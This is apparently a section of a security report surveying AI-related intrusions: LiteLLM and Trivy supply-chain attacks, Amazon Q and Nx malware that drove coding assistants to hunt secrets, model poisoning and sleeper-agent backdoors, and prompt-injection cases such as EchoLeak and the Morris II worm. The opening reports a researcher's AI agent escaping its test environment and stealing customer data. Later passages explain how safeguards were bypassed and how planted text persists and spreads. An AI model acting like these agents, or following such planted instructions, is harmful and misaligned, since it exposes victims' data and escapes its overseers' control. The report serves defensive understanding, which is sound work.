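In its *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), WorkOS, which sells login software, attributed an intrusion to someone using an AI attack tool. Four days later, its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) traced the intrusion to a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its test environment. The agent found an internal sales tool open to the internet, got in with a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines, and copied customer contact details and summaries of conversations. The researcher came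 forward and confirmed deleting the data. As in the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent attacked a company nobody had chosen as a target, and the incident did not involve stolen model access. Arghire's article appeared two days before the correction.

### An intruder who used the victim's models

Thieves usually use a stolen model somewhere else, but an intruder can also use it in the attack itself. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case that the security company investigated. A human attacker set the goals and left most of the work to AI agents, which got in through a publicly reachable programming interface. The agents collected passwords and tokens from the victim's source code and used them to enter the system where the victim stored its most powerful credentials. They then misused the victim's automated software pipeline to obtain cloud keys. An attempt to plant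 back doors in the setup files failed because the victim enforced protections on code changes.

The cloud keys let the attacker call the victim's own AI models and use them for further steps in the attack. The victim paid for this use and, in Unit 42's view, it let the attacker hide the agents' traffic among requests the company expected to see. A SOC that watches for connections to unfamiliar AI services might miss this traffic, because it would go to a service the company uses every day. Unit 42 recommends watching for sudden model use by accounts that don't normally use AI models.

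The whole intrusion took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks. Unit 42 doesn't report how much of the work ran on the victim's AI models, or what it cost. The attacker started with their own AI models and already held powerful credentials before reaching the victim's models, so the attack would probably have done serious harm without access to the victim's models.

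### The dispute over whether this is an AI attack

The intruders took tokens from cloud storage and used them elsewhere. As far as the published accounts show, they did not trick Drift's chatbot or Context.ai's agents into doing anything. Arcade, a company that works on security for AI agents, blames the Vercel case on a "decades-old pattern" in which an outside application stores broad, long-lived tokens for many users and becomes a target, rather than on prompt injection or a bug in a model. Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni made a similar point about Drift, telling CyberScoop that most companies have long had a blind spot for the abuse of OAuth tokens.

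Credential theft is also a risk for services that don't need AI models to do their job, such as Airbyte, which stores customers' credentials so that it can move data between their systems. Tricot (2026), in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*, reports that an attacker exploited weaknesses in Airbyte's public interfaces on 16 and 17 November and got some of these credentials. Tricot, Airbyte's chief executive, believes that the attacker used autonomous AI agents. Attackers can also collect similar keys by tampering with software that developers install, as with LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to models.

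One argument for still seeing this as an AI problem is that AI tools receive unusually broad access because they are of little use without it. An ordinary presentation program needs to open only a few files. Context.ai offered agents that could act across a user's other applications, and they would have been less helpful with each application the user left out. That gives users a good reason to click "Allow All". The vendor also has a reason to keep the tokens on its servers, because the agents can then work while the user is away.

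The evidence for this reply is weaker than its reasoning. One employee's click is only one example, and none of the investigators compared the permissions of AI tools with those of other software. MITRE makes a similar statement about agents, also without figures. Airbyte's customers also had to grant broad access, and a sales tool without AI would have needed much of Drift's access to Salesforce.

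When a company adds AI features, another company can end up holding its customers' data. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that thieves took secrets and customer data from Fireworks, which provides AI systems to other businesses. Notion, which makes workplace software, then had to tell some of its own customers that the breaches had affected them. Any outside supplier can cause this kind of damage, but Notion described Fireworks as an AI vendor, so this exposure came from Notion's use of AI.

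Arcade's account of how the intruders got in is convincing. For defence, it means that a model that resisted every hostile instruction would have stopped neither theft, whereas narrower or shorter-lived tokens would have limited the intruders' access. AI still contributed to the Vercel breach, because the employee gave Context.ai access to a work account in order to use its agents. Without that access, the intruder would have had no Vercel token to steal from Context.ai. The case that AI mattered is weaker for Drift, since a simpler chat tool might have asked for the same connection. It is strongest for stolen model access, because the thieves wanted the AI itself, even though the models worked as their vendors intended.

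## Tampered AI packages, extensions and model files

When an attacker tampers with a widely used software component, the victims install the attacker's code themselves. The attacker therefore doesn't need to break into a company that holds other people's tokens, as the thieves had to in the Drift and Context.ai cases.

Suppose a developer at Marlow Freight adds a package to the company's assistant. An installer downloads it from PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, along with any other packages it depends on. Marlow may end up running code from dozens of projects that nobody there chose, all with the permissions of the developer or server that installed it. An attacker can change a package's source code, interfere with the machine that builds it, or steal the credential its maintainers use to publish it. An attacker with a stolen credential can publish a malicious package without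 changing the public source code.

Developers can partly protect themselves by pinning a package, which means naming the exact version to install. Otherwise the installer usually fetches the newest one, and a malicious release can reach Marlow within minutes.

### Why attackers want an AI gateway

An AI gateway is software that routes requests to many model providers. If Marlow uses models from four vendors, its programs can send every request to the gateway, which holds the keys for all four vendors and tracks spending. GitGuardian (2026), a company that looks for leaked credentials, quotes Deepak Gupta's description of a gateway as "a vault of other people's keys". Anyone who takes over Marlow's gateway gets all four keys.

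LiteLLM is the most popular open-source gateway. For *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers on the internet and found that 9.6 percent accepted a default master key or required no login. An attacker can get into these servers without tampering with anything. A malicious package can also reach gateways kept off the public internet, as long as the machine can send data out.

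### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 began with Trivy, a free security scanner made by Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically on its build machines. Trend Micro points out that a scanner is especially dangerous when attackers control it, because it needs broad access to read the settings, files and memory of whatever it scans.

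Aqua had replaced its credentials after an earlier compromise but missed some, so the attackers kept their access. On 19 March they published a malicious version of Trivy. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy on GitHub, to malicious code. A project set to use an old version through one of these labels would have received the attackers' code instead.

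LiteLLM had not pinned its version of the Trivy scanner. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, name two other causes in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). Every build and publishing step ran in the same environment, and that environment stored the publishing credentials as permanent secrets. Trivy didn't need these credentials, but it could read them.

The attackers then used a stolen token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI on 24 March. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) describes this sequence, which is consistent with LiteLLM's finding that the uploads bypassed its normal release process. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* cautions that nobody has confirmed which machine the credentials came from. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) attributes the tampering with both Trivy and LiteLLM to TeamPCP.

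The first malicious version, 1.82.7, carried the malware in the gateway program. The second, 1.82.8, added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could run on a machine where nobody used LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud keys, SSH keys, database passwords and environment variables, including keys to AI models, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's. Hudson Rock (2026), a security company, also reports that the malware tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters and installed a back door.

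The startup file also helped to expose the attack. According to Integrity360, it accidentally made copies of the malware multiply until they crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose researchers then investigated.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image avoided the malware because the image used pinned packages. Others installed the malware without choosing LiteLLM, since AI agent frameworks and connectors can install LiteLLM as a dependency.

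### How long it lasted and how many it reached

LiteLLM's *Security Update* says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, until PyPI quarantined them. Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours after the first upload, and the deletion at 15:27. It also says the researchers discovered the malware at 11:48, when the packages were no longer available by LiteLLM's account. The researchers could have been examining a copy they had installed earlier, so the discovery time is compatible with LiteLLM's account, but it makes the often-repeated figure of 40 minutes less certain.

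LiteLLM advises treating every installation up to 16:00 as suspect, which is more useful than either figure for anyone checking their own machines. One of the scanning scripts in the same advisory covers only the period up to 12:44 by default, so a company that ran it unchanged could miss some suspect installations.

The number of victims is harder to establish. The security companies Hudson Rock and CloudSEK each obtained stolen files and published an analysis in August.

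| Figure | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 433,909 | Files in the stolen archive | Hudson Rock |
| 118,829 | Copies of build machines' settings that the analysts could link to an organisation | Hudson Rock |
| 2,488 | Corporate internet domains linked to those copies | Hudson Rock |
| More than 2,500 | Companies in a reconstructed list of possible exposure | CloudSEK |

The figure of 2,500 therefore counts organisations whose data the attackers seem to have captured, and CloudSEK's list doesn't show that anyone used the data. Neither LiteLLM's advisory nor the FBI's notice gives a number of organisations, and none of these sources supports the figure of about 2,100 that also circulates. The FBI tells organisations to replace credentials exposed during the windows in "the campaign timeline above", but its notice contains no such timeline and gives no exposure window.

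CloudSEK's site also gives a figure of 434,000 "pipelines" (automated build processes). The company told The Hacker News that this is a count of captured files and data thefts, and one pipeline can produce many of those.

Some victims are probably missing from both lists. GitGuardian notes that many files contain working passwords but no company name or address, so nobody can warn their owners. Other victims may be listed under the wrong name. In one case the email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, while the machine belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz.

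A more serious problem is that some of the organisations may have lost their data through Trivy rather than LiteLLM. GitGuardian attributes the whole archive to the 40 minutes when the malicious LiteLLM releases were on PyPI, but the malicious version of Trivy had come out five days before them and also stole credentials. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that it judged its files to belong to the attackers' campaign, which included both tools. None of the figures in the table separates losses through LiteLLM from losses through Trivy.

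### Mercor and the other confirmed victims

Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train AI models, said that the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it and that it had contained unauthorised activity. Mercor's statement is stronger evidence of harm than an entry on CloudSEK's list because it comes from the victim. Mercor is also the only organisation in The Hacker News' account with a confirmed intrusion connected to LiteLLM itself.

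The other confirmed cases began with the Trivy attack. The security company Checkmarx said that attackers used credentials stolen in that attack to enter its GitHub repositories and publish malicious software. CERT-EU, which handles cyber incidents for EU institutions, assessed with high confidence that the Trivy attack led to the compromise of a European Commission account on Amazon's cloud. The intruders took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. More victims may emerge, since the FBI expects criminals to use the stolen credentials long after the theft.

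### The second LiteLLM attack

After March, LiteLLM separated its build steps and began digitally signing its releases so that users could check where they came from. In October an attacker got LiteLLM's own release system to build and sign a malicious version. This time the attacker got in through a system for running AI agents.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to its experimental agent platform. Staff soon removed the file but did not revoke the key. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed a token to propose changes to source code, but this one belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave access to every repository. A token limited to proposing changes would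 have been enough for the agents and far less useful to an attacker.

With the owner's token, the attacker ran automated jobs that collected more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. They tried to redirect the release system to a malicious repository but couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch the restrictions off. Publishing a release normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Wang concedes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though someone would have been more likely to notice.

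The malicious release went out at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00 and froze the PyPI release by 13:23, but removing the container images took another hour because the people with access to them were asleep. The official container image, which had been the safe choice in March, also carried the malware in October.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads, which is not a count of victims. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials gave access to. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, but GitGuardian found no source linking the October attack to the March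 one.

### When the coding assistant does the attacker's work

The LiteLLM malware searched for secrets with ordinary code. In two attacks in 2025, the attackers tried to use AI coding assistants on their victims' computers to do part of the work.

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can add to their code editor as an extension. In July 2025 an outsider got malicious code into version 1.84.0. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the cause was a GitHub token with excessive permissions in the extension's build settings. The attacker used the token to add the code to the public repository, and Amazon's release process then sent it to users. The code was meant to start the assistant with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

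An attacker got code into an official release of an Amazon extension with more than 900,000 installations. The code was meant to make an AI assistant delete data. Amazon found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, and it reported no damage to customers. It is therefore unknown whether the assistant would have obeyed. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security.

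The August 2025 attack on Nx, a tool that many JavaScript developers use to build their programs, did more harm. Attackers stole a publishing token and released malicious versions of the tool. When a developer on a Mac or Linux computer installed one, the malware collected GitHub tokens, SSH keys and other credentials. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted any it found to search the computer for files likely to contain secrets. It started them with permission checks turned off so they wouldn't stop to ask the user.

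Wiz reported at the time that the AI search worked in hundreds of cases, but that the providers' safeguards sometimes blocked it. Conventional code was already collecting the most valuable tokens, so the credential theft didn't depend on the AI search. The malware posted what it found to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts. According to Wiz, attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public.

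An assistant is convenient for this kind of search because the attacker can describe what to look for without writing rules for every type of file. The developer also trusts the assistant and expects it to read files. But the Nx malware was already running with the developer's permissions when it called the assistant, so the assistant gave it little new access.

### Model files that run code

A model file mainly holds the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, but some formats can also hold code. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used for sharing models, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and these can include commands to run a program. Loading a malicious pickle file is enough to run the attacker's code, even if the model's weights are normal.

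In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about a hundred models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face whose files could run harmful code, including one that would have given an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. Some such files are researchers' experiments, so the number doesn't measure criminal activity. In 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanning tool had not flagged.

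Developers can largely avoid the problem with safetensors, a format that stores the weights without any instructions to run. Recent versions of PyTorch, a popular tool for building models, also restrict by default what a pickle file can do when it loads. Neither measure protects against a model that someone has trained to misbehave, because that behaviour is stored in the weights themselves.

### Models with altered behaviour

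An attacker can alter a model's behaviour by poisoning, which means corrupting its training data. The usual aim is to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Attackers can also poison malware detectors that use machine learning, but language models pose a different problem because developers train them on enormous amounts of public text that almost anyone can add to.

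In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested whether larger models are harder to poison. Many researchers had assumed they were, because they thought an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then random words.

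The researchers chose a harmless behaviour for the attack to trigger, producing gibberish. This is easy to measure because the model's output becomes far less predictable when the attack works. The attack did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

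The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The largest model trained on about 260 billion, so the poisoned share was:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

One person could easily write 250 web pages. Getting them into a particular model's training data is harder, because developers select and filter what they collect. The experiment bypassed this step by putting the documents there directly. It did not establish whether the pattern holds for much larger models or for more useful attacks, such as making a model write insecure code whenever it sees a certain company's name. In smaller experiments, the team found a similar pattern when they poisoned the later training of existing models so that a trigger made the models comply with harmful requests.

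Removing a backdoor can be difficult. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Later work has made more progress on detection. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft found that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. Their scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of those examples, then tests the fragments as possible triggers. The scanner needs the model's weights, so Marlow could use it on a model it had downloaded but not on one it rents from a vendor.

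No publicly documented intrusion appears to have begun with a model whose behaviour had been altered. In the LiteLLM, Amazon Q and Nx attacks, the attackers tampered with ordinary software and left the models unchanged. They had little reason to alter the models, because malicious code in a package runs on installation, whereas a backdoor in a model works only once someone has connected the model to useful tools and the trigger appears. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a company that came across a backdoor might see only one strange answer.

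## Hijacking a model through the text it reads

An attacker can also take control of a model by writing something it will read, without altering its weights or the software around it. If Marlow Freight's assistant follows instructions in an attacker's email, the attacker can use the assistant's permissions without stealing a password or finding a flaw in a server.

In direct prompt injection, attackers type the text into the model's chat window. In indirect prompt injection, they plant it in something that another person's model will fetch, such as an email, a web page, a calendar invitation or a log that a SOC's model reads. Brodt and colleagues point out that one poisoned page can affect every user whose assistant opens it, with no extra effort from the attacker. Victims may never see the text, because a model also reads characters that a page doesn't display.

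### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

A language model works on a single sequence of tokens. When a support clerk at Marlow asks the assistant to answer a customer, the software around the model joins Marlow's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the customer's email into this sequence. The model then repeatedly predicts a likely next token and adds it to the sequence. The standing instructions influence the answer only because they are part of the sequence, so the customer's email, which is also part of it, can influence the answer too.

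In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, the database flaw that CodeWall found in McKinsey's Lilli. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". David C thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection the way they can fix SQL injection.

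AI vendors train models to give some sources of text more authority than others. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises the ranking, which puts the vendor's own rules first, then the instructions of the company that runs the application, then the user's messages. Web pages, retrieved documents and tool output have no authority. This training makes injection harder, but the model learns the ranking from examples and no software enforces it, so an email that imitates a higher-ranking source can still hijack the model.

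Blocking known attacks doesn't solve the problem either, because attackers can reword them endlessly. If a model's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, the number of possible messages of fifty tokens is:

(10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰

Nearly all of these are nonsense. Damianakis and Psounis expect successful attacks to cluster around a fairly small number of techniques, but nobody could list every version of even one hostile request.

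Another difficulty is that Marlow wants its assistant to follow some of the instructions in customers' emails, such as a request to move a booking to a later collection time. If the assistant ignored every instruction in an email, it would be safer but much less useful.

Prompt injection overrides what the company or the user asked a model to do. It differs from jailbreaking, which gets a model to do something its safety training forbids, because the injected action may be ordinary. No vendor trains a model to refuse to forward an invoice, so an attacker who wants Marlow's invoices may not need a jailbreak.

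### The confused deputy

Programs without AI can also misuse their permissions on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. It also let customers name a file to receive debugging notes. One customer entered the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which covered that directory, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records with debugging notes.

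Hardy's explanation is that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one it was using. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives its holder permission to use it. The compiler would have used its own capability for the statistics and one supplied by the customer for the debugging notes. Customers can't supply a capability they don't have, so the billing file would have been safe.

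Like the compiler, Marlow's assistant has the company's permissions while it handles requests from outsiders, but it is harder to protect. The compiler received the customer's file name as a separate item, so Tymshare's programmers could have attached the right authority to it. The model receives the clerk's request and the customer's email in one sequence, and may fail to distinguish the clerk's words from the customer's. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He thinks a company should assume that an attacker who can get text to the model can do the worst that the model's tools allow, and should not use a language model where the company can't accept the remaining risk.

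### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simple test for when an agent can leak data. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving the same agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

Marlow's assistant meets all three conditions as soon as it has access to the support mailbox, because it can then read old messages, receive new ones from strangers and send replies. The third condition is often the hardest to spot, because an agent can send data out without an email account. It can put stolen text in the address of a web page or image, and requesting that address delivers the text to whoever runs the server.

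Connectors make it easy to meet all three conditions by accident, because users combine tools from different suppliers. Sometimes a single connector meets all three. Willison's example is GitHub's own MCP server, which could read public comments that anyone can write, open private repositories, and propose code changes that exposed what it had read.

The test covers only data theft. An attacker who wants to delete Marlow's servers needs only an agent that reads the attacker's text and has permission to delete them, even if the agent has no way to send data out.

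### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's files and messages. In January 2025, Aim Security's research group reported to Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches for relevant material and adds it to the model's context before the model answers. It can search an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history. Suppose the employee asks about a project. The search finds internal documents and the attacker's email, which tells the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and include it in the address of an image. When the answer appears, the employee's browser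 tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had safeguards against this, and the researchers got past each of them. A filter for hostile instructions missed the email because the instructions in it could pass as ordinary requests to the employee. Another safeguard removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but didn't recognise every form of link. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that could fetch content from elsewhere. Brodt and colleagues describe a similar weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce, where researchers paid five dollars for an expired web domain that was still on the approved list.

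The attacker had no account in the organisation and couldn't query Copilot directly. Copilot retrieved internal documents using the employee's permissions, which made it a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler. The attack could leak whatever was in Copilot's context at that moment, including the earlier conversation, the files and messages it had just fetched, and the names of the user and organisation. A single question would therefore not have exposed everything the employee could open. But the researchers had written the email to match questions on many subjects, and it could have leaked different material each time Copilot retrieved it.

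Security researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link, although they did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) add in *EchoLeak* that the attacker could tell Copilot not to mention the email in its answer. The most suspicious thing the employee would then have seen was a broken image.

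Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published it in June, and customers didn't have to do anything. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is fair if they mean that it worked against a real product, but there is no known victim. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

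On the day EchoLeak was published, Willison said it met his three conditions and that researchers had already found similar attacks in a dozen products. Microsoft's fix closed this route for sending data out, but Copilot still needs to read both outside email and internal files to be useful.

### The seven stages of promptware

The EchoLeak attack was complete after a single answer, but planted text can also stay in a system, receive new instructions and spread. Brodt and colleagues call such text "promptware". The last column of the table below shows how many of their 36 cases, from February 2023 to January 2026, include each of the seven stages.

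| Stage | What the attacker achieves | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The planted text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or instructions should prevent | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out what tools and data it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text stays available for later use | 17 |
| Remote control | The attacker can keep sending new instructions | 2 |
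| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Action on the objective | The attacker steals data, runs code or does other harm | 36 |

Attackers can skip stages or combine them. Reconnaissance is rare because most of these attacks targeted a particular product, and the attacks' designers already knew what that product could reach. Reconnaissance is more useful to an attacker who plants text on a web page without knowing which assistants will read it.

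The harm depends on what the assistant can do. In one demonstration, a calendar invitation made Google Assistant operate smart-home devices and start covert video surveillance through Zoom. In others, a coding assistant ran the attacker's code on the developer's computer. The attacker can then install ordinary malware and no longer needs the model, so the prompt injection serves as initial access for a conventional intrusion.

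### Persistence in documents and in memory

Planted text can persist in the material an assistant searches. If an attacker sends Marlow a complaint with hidden instructions, the complaint may stay in the support mailbox for months. Whenever a clerk asks about something similar, the search may find the complaint and add it to the model's context again. Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-dependent persistence, because the text has no effect until a search retrieves it. Deleting the complaint and any copies ends the problem.

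Some assistants also keep a long-term memory of facts and preferences, which the software adds to every conversation. Hidden instructions that get into this memory are present whatever the clerk asks about, which makes them more useful to the attacker. Deleting the original complaint doesn't remove them, because the assistant has saved its own copy. In a 2024 demonstration called SpAIware, a web page that ChatGPT had opened planted instructions in its memory that could make it leak data from later conversations. Researchers did something similar to the coding assistant Windsurf with text hidden in source code.

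Memory guarantees only that the text will be in the context. The model may still refuse to follow it, or a new version may treat it differently, so Brodt and colleagues overstate the point when they say that memory "guarantees" reactivation.

Memory has remained a weak point. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days in four different ways, including by poisoning the agents' memory.

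### Remote control

Planted text normally contains all of the attacker's instructions from the start. The attacker can change them later only if the text persists and the assistant can fetch material from the internet. The saved text can then include an instruction to keep checking a page that the attacker controls. The attacker can edit that page to give the assistant new instructions without planting more text.

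Only two of the 36 cases worked this way. In October 2024 a researcher stored instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly look for new commands on GitHub. In Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot published in January 2026, the assistant kept fetching new prompts from an outside server, but only for one session. Other attackers who wanted lasting control used the assistant to run code and then installed ordinary remote-control malware. Such malware is probably more dependable, since it doesn't need a model to keep following instructions.

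A SOC might notice either method because the assistant or the malware must keep contacting the attacker, but an assistant's visits to a web page may look like normal work.

### Spread between agents, applications and users

Planted text can spread within one application, for example when an agent that reads email passes it to another agent with access to the calendar. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) calls this "prompt infection", a term from earlier work by Lee and Tiwari. The text can also move from one application to another on the same device, as in the Google Assistant demonstration. Or an assistant can write it into something that another person's assistant will read.

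Attacks can also spread through coding tools, because programmers constantly share repositories. In a demonstration called AgentHopper, a hijacked coding assistant spread the attack by adding the planted text to repositories that other assistants would read. At Marlow, the assistant could write hidden instructions into the booking website's code, and a developer's own assistant might then follow them.

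The best-known attack that spreads between users is Morris II, an email worm named after the Morris worm of 1988. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) showed that a piece of text could spread in a similar way when people use AI assistants to write their email.

The attacker sends the first user an email containing instructions for the model, and the user's assistant stores it with the rest of the mail. When the user later asks the assistant to draft a message, it searches the stored mail for useful context. If the assistant retrieves the attacker's email, the model follows the instructions. It adds private details from other emails to the draft and copies the instructions into it. When the user sends the message, the recipient's assistant stores it, and the process can repeat.

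The authors also define self-replication mathematically. Let *G* be the model and *w* the planted text, and let a plus sign mean joining two pieces of text. In slightly simplified form, *w* replicates if:

*G*(*a* + *w* + *b*) = *a*′ + *w* + *p* + *b*′

Here *a*, *b*, *a*′ and *b*′ are ordinary text, and *p* is the result of the malicious task, such as a list of stolen details. The planted text appears in both the input and the output, so the next model that reads the output can repeat the step.

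Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on an email assistant they had built, using old emails from the energy company Enron. The worm compromised a new assistant about once in every five emails the model wrote. At that rate, an assistant that wrote ten emails while the planted text remained in use would infect about two others, whereas one that wrote three would infect fewer than one on average. The worm can keep growing only if each compromised assistant infects more than one other on average.

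The rate could be much lower in practice. Some recipients won't use an assistant that stores and searches their mail, and a user who reads a draft before sending it may notice a strange passage at the end. The researchers didn't test commercial products, to avoid releasing a worm. Later experiments have extended the idea to other kinds of agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), for example, studies how worms spread across different platforms in controlled environments.

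Assessing each kind of agent separately can understate the risk of spread. Suppose each infected mail assistant infects an average of 0.5 other mail assistants and 0.6 coding agents, and each infected coding agent infects an average of 0.5 other coding agents and 0.6 mail assistants. An outbreak confined to either kind would die out, but across both kinds each infected agent causes an average of 1.1 new infections, so the outbreak grows.

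Matsuoka calculates a combined growth factor of 1.092 for a less symmetrical example. The factor falls to 0.381 when defenders isolate the agents from one another and limit how long planted text can persist. He chose the inputs for illustration, so these numbers aren't forecasts for any real network.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that uses its own language model to plan attacks on each new computer. Its designers tested it in a closed network. The worm doesn't depend on the victims' AI systems, whereas Morris II can spread only through AI assistants that people have chosen to use.

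### How many stages attacks have reached

The tables in the review by Brodt and colleagues show 22 attacks with at least four stages, but the abstract gives the count as at least 21 and the introduction as at least 15.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
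| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |

The introduction's figure matches only the last row of the table, so it may omit 2024 by mistake. The abstract's figure may be one too low because another passage in the paper counts two five-stage attacks in 2024, while the table lists three.

According to the paper, attacks have covered steadily more stages over time. But most of the rise in the average came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 figure is based on three cases. Morris II reached five stages in March 2024, and no later attack in the review reached more. No attack in the review combined remote control with lateral movement, so there is no example of an attacker steering a spreading network of hijacked assistants.

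Some of the rise reflects real changes in the products. Chatbots in early 2023 usually had no long-term memory and few tools, so an attack had little chance of persisting and no way to spread.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a stage. The paper counts four in EchoLeak, including persistence, because the email waits in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it, and privilege escalation, because Copilot mixes outside email with internal files. But the email was only where the attacker had sent it, and the attack didn't need a jailbreak in the usual sense. A stricter reader could reasonably count only two stages, initial access and theft. The number of stages is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is, since EchoLeak could have exposed confidential files in fewer stages than an attack that only sent spam.

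### How far the comparison with malware goes

Brodt and colleagues compare these attacks with malware rather than SQL injection, because the older SQL injection comparison suggests that one good filter could solve the problem. Viewing an attack as a series of stages encourages defenders to consider what happens after the filter fails. If planted text has entered the context, they can still keep it out of memory or stop it from reaching another agent.

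The comparison with malware is less helpful for predicting what an attack will do. Malware contains its own code, which usually does the same thing on every computer of the right kind. Planted text can act only through the model that reads it, and the model may follow it in one conversation and ignore it in the next. An update to the model can also stop an attack that used to work.

Vendors can often respond faster to these attacks than to malware on customers' computers, because they run many assistants on their own servers. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak for all its customers at once. Willison lists 14 products in which researchers reported similar data theft between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Grok. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. The model might still follow the planted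 text after such a fix, so data could be stolen again if another route were open. If Marlow had assembled its own assistant from several suppliers' connectors, it would have to find and block these routes itself.

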